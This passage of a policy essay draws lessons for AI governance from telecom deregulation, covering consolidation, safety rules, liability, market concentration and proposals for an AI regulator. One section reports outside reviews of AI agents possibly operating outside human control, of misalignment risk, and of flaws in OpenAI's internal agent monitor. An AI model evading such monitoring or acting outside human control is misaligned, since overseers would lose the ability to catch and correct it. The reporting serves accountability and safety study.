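Local telephone service is the main exception. The government worked hard to help rivals enter the market, but most of them leased the incumbent's network, and much of the competition ended when the incumbent no longer had to lease it to them. Mobile companies had their own spectrum. Websites needed less help because they cost so little to start, although they relied on the rules that kept telephone lines open to internet providers. In cable and radio, Congress relaxed limits on prices or ownership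 without adding many new wires or frequencies, and few new companies entered.

### Mergers

Consolidation followed in every industry where anyone tracked it, but it did not always hurt consumers. Radio listeners lost little, and mobile prices kept falling after the 2004 and 2005 mergers, though economists disagree about the 2020 merger. The Bell mergers are harder to defend because they removed potential competitors.

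Light regulation can't be the only cause of this consolidation. Hundt points out that four studios control Hollywood and three record labels own most popular songs, and neither industry ever had telephone-style regulation. He blames the advantage that large digital networks have over small ones.

### Safety rules after disasters

Binding safety duties usually came after a visible failure, with delays that varied widely. The FCC acted three months after the failed 911 call in Houston, 18 months after the 2012 derecho and 21 months after Hurricane Katrina. It made the roaming agreement mandatory more than three and a half years after Hurricane Michael. The 1998 children's privacy law is an exception, since Congress passed it after a survey of websites rather than a disaster. The backup-power rule never took effect, and the FCC withdrew its network security ruling within a year.

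An advantage of waiting is that investigators learn which precautions would have helped. After the derecho, the FCC could make specific best practices mandatory instead of guessing which ones to require. But waiting makes sense only if society can tolerate the first failure.

### Does the choice of cases bias the comparison?

All eight cases come from communications, where digital technology was cutting costs quickly. Prices would probably have fallen and service improved under almost any law, which makes light rules look better than they were. The emergency-calling and security cases make light rules look worse, because the FCC investigates outages but writes no report on a year without one. These cases can therefore show that voluntary standards sometimes fail, but not how often.

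Other industries offer evidence both for and against light-touch regulation. Hundt notes that computer hardware and software had long benefited from a lack of regulation, but he also partly blames lax regulation for the housing bubble that ended in the 2008 financial crash.

Congress ended most price controls on airlines and railroads but kept federal safety regulation, which makes them a useful comparison. It freed airline fares and routes in 1978 and most railroad prices in 1980, and both fares and freight rates then fell substantially, adjusted for inflation. Both industries also consolidated. The four biggest airlines' share of domestic traffic rose from a little over half in the late 1970s to about 80% by the mid-2010s. The number of large railroads fell from about 40 in 1980 to six in 2023, though regulators had also raised the revenue a railroad needed to count as large. No American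 passenger airline had a mass-casualty crash between February 2009 and January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people. Flying was already getting safer before 1978, however, so deregulation deserves little credit for that trend. Railroads had about 11 train accidents per million train-miles in 1980 and fewer than 3 by 2010, according to Federal Railroad Administration figures. Deregulation deserves more credit for this improvement, since railroads used their higher profits to repair neglected track, partly because derailments are expensive for them. These examples are good evidence that an industry can set its own prices without becoming more dangerous, but they do not show what happens when safety rules are also removed.

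### Market structure and capital in AI

AI is several markets with different levels of competition. Tom Wheeler's essay for Brookings describes four layers: chips, the cloud computing centers that run them, AI models, and the applications built on those models. By most estimates, Nvidia had at least 80% of the market for AI chips in 2025, which alone gives an HHI of at least 6,400. In cloud computing, Synergy Research Group put the worldwide shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about 30%, 20% and 13% in mid-2025. Those shares contribute 900 + 400 + 169 = 1,469 to the index, and smaller companies add little, so the market was somewhat below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

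The market for AI models is more competitive. Several companies sell advanced models, and others release models that anyone can download. Wheeler thinks this competition is already reducing profit margins and that developers will look for profits in applications. The model market therefore looks more like mobile service in 2001, when there were six national carriers, than like local telephone service before 1996. But the six carriers later became three, and Hundt expects many of today's AI companies to fail or merge.

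AI needs far more capital than the early web did. Two students could start a search engine in the 1990s, but training a leading AI model takes huge data centers. In late 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they would spend a combined total of roughly $290 billion on capital investment that year, much of it for AI. The whole American broadband industry invested an average of about $90 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. The boom in AI investment began without a federal law overriding state AI rules, so companies evidently don't need one to invest heavily, though such a law might lead them to invest more.

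Some AI developers depend on competitors for computing power, much as new telephone companies depended on the Bells. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which own stakes in the company and also sell their own models. The comparison is limited because Anthropic can choose among several suppliers, while a new telephone company in 1998 could usually lease from only one local network.

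The telephone bust is a more worrying precedent. Hundt recalls that in the late 1990s many investors believed internet traffic was doubling every three to six months, when it was doubling about once a year. Traffic that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, so companies were building for up to eight times the actual growth. AI investment already accounts for much of the economy's growth. Hundt cites the economist Jason Furman's calculation that information processing equipment and software made up 4% of US output but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. The 92% figure overstates AI's net contribution, because the category includes all kinds of computers and software and many of the chips were imported. Still, a sudden fall in spending would affect much more of the economy than the AI companies. AI chips also become outdated within several years, whereas fiber laid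 in 1999 was still useful twenty years later.

### Switching costs and speed

A person can try a different chatbot in minutes, and software companies can often send the same request to several models. Leaving a chatbot doesn't mean losing touch with friends, as leaving Facebook might. Competition should therefore discipline AI companies better than it did local telephone monopolies or social networks, at least on price and everyday quality.

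This could change as AI becomes part of other products. Google's Gemini, for example, is built into Gmail and Samsung phones. A business that organizes its work around one company's AI tools may also find it expensive to leave. Wheeler expects developers to create such dependence deliberately. The closest precedents are default placement in search and telephone number portability. A right to move data and settings to another AI service could make switching easier for AI customers, as number portability did for phone customers, without making any company lease its models to rivals.

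AI also changes much faster than the networks did. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year despite its chief executive's calls for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that speed, detailed rules may be obsolete before courts finish reviewing them. Speed is equally a problem for a policy of waiting for failures. If regulators take 18 months to respond to an accident, as they did after the derecho, developers may have released several newer generations of models by then.

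### Who bears the harm, and can anyone undo it?

An AI developer loses customers if its model gives poor answers, but it bears much less of the harm if a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. Phone companies' outages and breaches likewise mostly hurt other people. Lawsuits could make developers pay for more of this harm, but the law here is undeveloped. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* explains that most software disputes are settled by private contracts and license agreements, which don't deal properly with negligence or physical damage. It cites the legal scholars Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, who found that no court had treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. The 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube suggest that juries are willing to hold companies responsible for how they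 design their products, though the verdicts may not survive appeal.

Section 230 may protect AI companies less than it protected platforms, because it doesn't cover material that a company creates itself. But Hundt asks whether companies will claim its protection when their AI agents post on other people's websites. Neither supporters nor critics of a minimal AI law can be sure whether AI will have the same legal protection as the early internet.

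Mistakes in price regulation were fairly easy to undo, as Congress's reversals on cable showed, but mergers were harder, as the failed attempt to replace Sprint showed. In AI, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the restriction within weeks. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the case for checking such a model before release is stronger.

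Excessive rules can also be hard to undo. In the 1950s AT&T, with the FCC's support, blocked the sale of the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece for privacy, and overturning the decision took nearly eight years of litigation. A similar rule for AI could delay a useful medical or educational product for years, and the harm would be less visible than harm from an accident.

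### Voluntary safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Leading AI companies now let outsiders examine their safety work more closely than phone companies ever did. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents these companies use internally, including the risk of agents operating outside human control. The FCC, by contrast, keeps phone companies' outage reports confidential.

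Later reviews were more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that people had not intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions. The review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on the company's internal report.

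METR got much more information for a second assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to check much of the reasoning.

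Outside researchers tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. This is good evidence that voluntary review can lead to improvements without a disaster or a fine.

Such access can also fall short of what a company promised. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, but no regulator can enforce that pledge. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but judged that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge.

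The timing of outside tests matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished version of a model would have missed some recent incidents that began much earlier in development. A model may do serious harm inside the company before release, and the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo would gain work from wider access for outside evaluators, but its argument fits the telephone record, in which investigators often found that companies had not followed their own good written standards.

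Voluntary information sharing between companies has a mixed record. CSIS describes a federal program for exchanging information on cyber threats that many businesses joined, but few shared anything useful. Sharing has worked better in aviation, where airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that circulates them anonymously. Companies had less to fear from sharing because the reports did not go directly to competitors or regulators. AI developers could copy this system, but aviation also has binding safety rules and official accident investigations. States are beginning to add some binding requirements for AI, including an Illinois requirement that large developers hire independent auditors from 2028.

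### Should the United States create an AI commission?

Hundt wants Congress to create a bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Commission, modeled partly on the FCC of the 1990s. It would work with the states on issues including dangerous uses of AI, worker retraining, power for data centers and competition with China. It would also plan for a fall in AI investment. Hundt cites the FCC's expert staff, its nearly unanimous votes and the program that helped connect more than 90% of American classrooms to the internet within a few years.

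Hundt's own history gives some reasons for caution about an AI commission. The FCC did not foresee the dominance of social media or prevent the telephone bust, though Hundt doubts that it could have prevented the bust on its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another agency created in response to a new technology, did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The FCC also became less stable after Hundt left, as its reversals on broadband showed. An AI commission would need clear powers in its statute to avoid the same instability.

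Levin makes a narrower case for an expert regulator. He would abolish the FCC, move its spectrum work to the Commerce Department and create a digital regulator whose staff could notice mistakes and correct them. He also objects to overriding state laws without replacing them. When Congress displaced state telephone rules in 1996, it wrote detailed federal ones.

Thierer replies in the same interview that Congress has every right to keep a field free of regulation, and that the federal government already has 411 agencies. He would give the federal government authority over AI that crosses state lines and set up a standing process to decide which matters belong to the states. He is open to giving the Commerce Department's AI standards center more authority. The remaining disagreement is therefore partly about whether to build a new agency or strengthen an existing one, but Thierer would also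 override far more state law than Levin's argument supports.

### Do agencies freeze markets in place?

Jamison warns that an AI agency would write rules based on today's products and hold back the industry as those products changed. He is especially skeptical of rules that depend on the type of model, its use or the industry using it. Telecommunications offers plenty of support for his view. The 1996 Act created special rules for telephone companies entering the video business, which few companies ever used but which remain on the books. Thierer adds that the FCC kept its Morse code rules until 2007. A 1983 law required the agency to decide on new technologies within a year and put the burden of proof on their opponents, but he says the FCC mostly ignored it.

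But some old regulatory categories helped innovation. From the 1960s the FCC separated data services from basic telephone service, left data services unregulated and made telephone companies open their lines to them. Jamison acknowledges that this unintentionally helped the web grow. His warning applies most strongly to rules that decide who may enter a market or what a product must look like, and less to a duty to report serious incidents, which need not depend on how a model works. The voluntary approach is also prone to inertia. AT&T's 2024 outage involved lapses in precautions that the industry had known about for a decade or more.

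### Open access and "regulatory debt"

Wheeler would regulate the behavior of dominant companies instead of particular technologies. He would first require them to offer computing power, models and distribution on fair and non-discriminatory terms, subject to national security and safety. An expert agency could then oversee safety, civil rights and consumer protection. He argues that access must come first because nobody can audit a system without it.

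But auditors and competitors need different kinds of access. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence without Anthropic having to license its models to rivals. A duty to sell computing power fairly would also bring back the hardest problem from local telephone service, setting a price that helps rivals without discouraging construction. Wheeler's proposals on portability and default placement have better precedents, because number portability and interconnection kept working long after most forced leasing had ended.

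Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace the trouble to older gaps in the law. Programmers call it "technical debt" when they take shortcuts that make later work harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that governments build up a similar debt when they rely on laws written for other purposes instead of passing suitable new ones. They cite the use of export controls against Anthropic's models as an example. They want a new agency to handle safety testing, competition and data protection together.

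Ramzanali and Lenhart also question whether the AI industry could regulate itself through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one for AI in 2026, and Altman praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version without similar laws behind it would look more like the phone industry's voluntary agreements.

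The FCC's experience supports much of Ramzanali and Lenhart's argument. The agency tried to regulate broadband using telephone categories and network security using a 1994 wiretap law, and neither effort lasted. But a complete overhaul would require Congress to settle disputes over privacy, competition and AI safety at once, and Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law in the 26 years since the FTC asked for one. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that narrower laws for the few leading AI developers may be necessary in the meantime.
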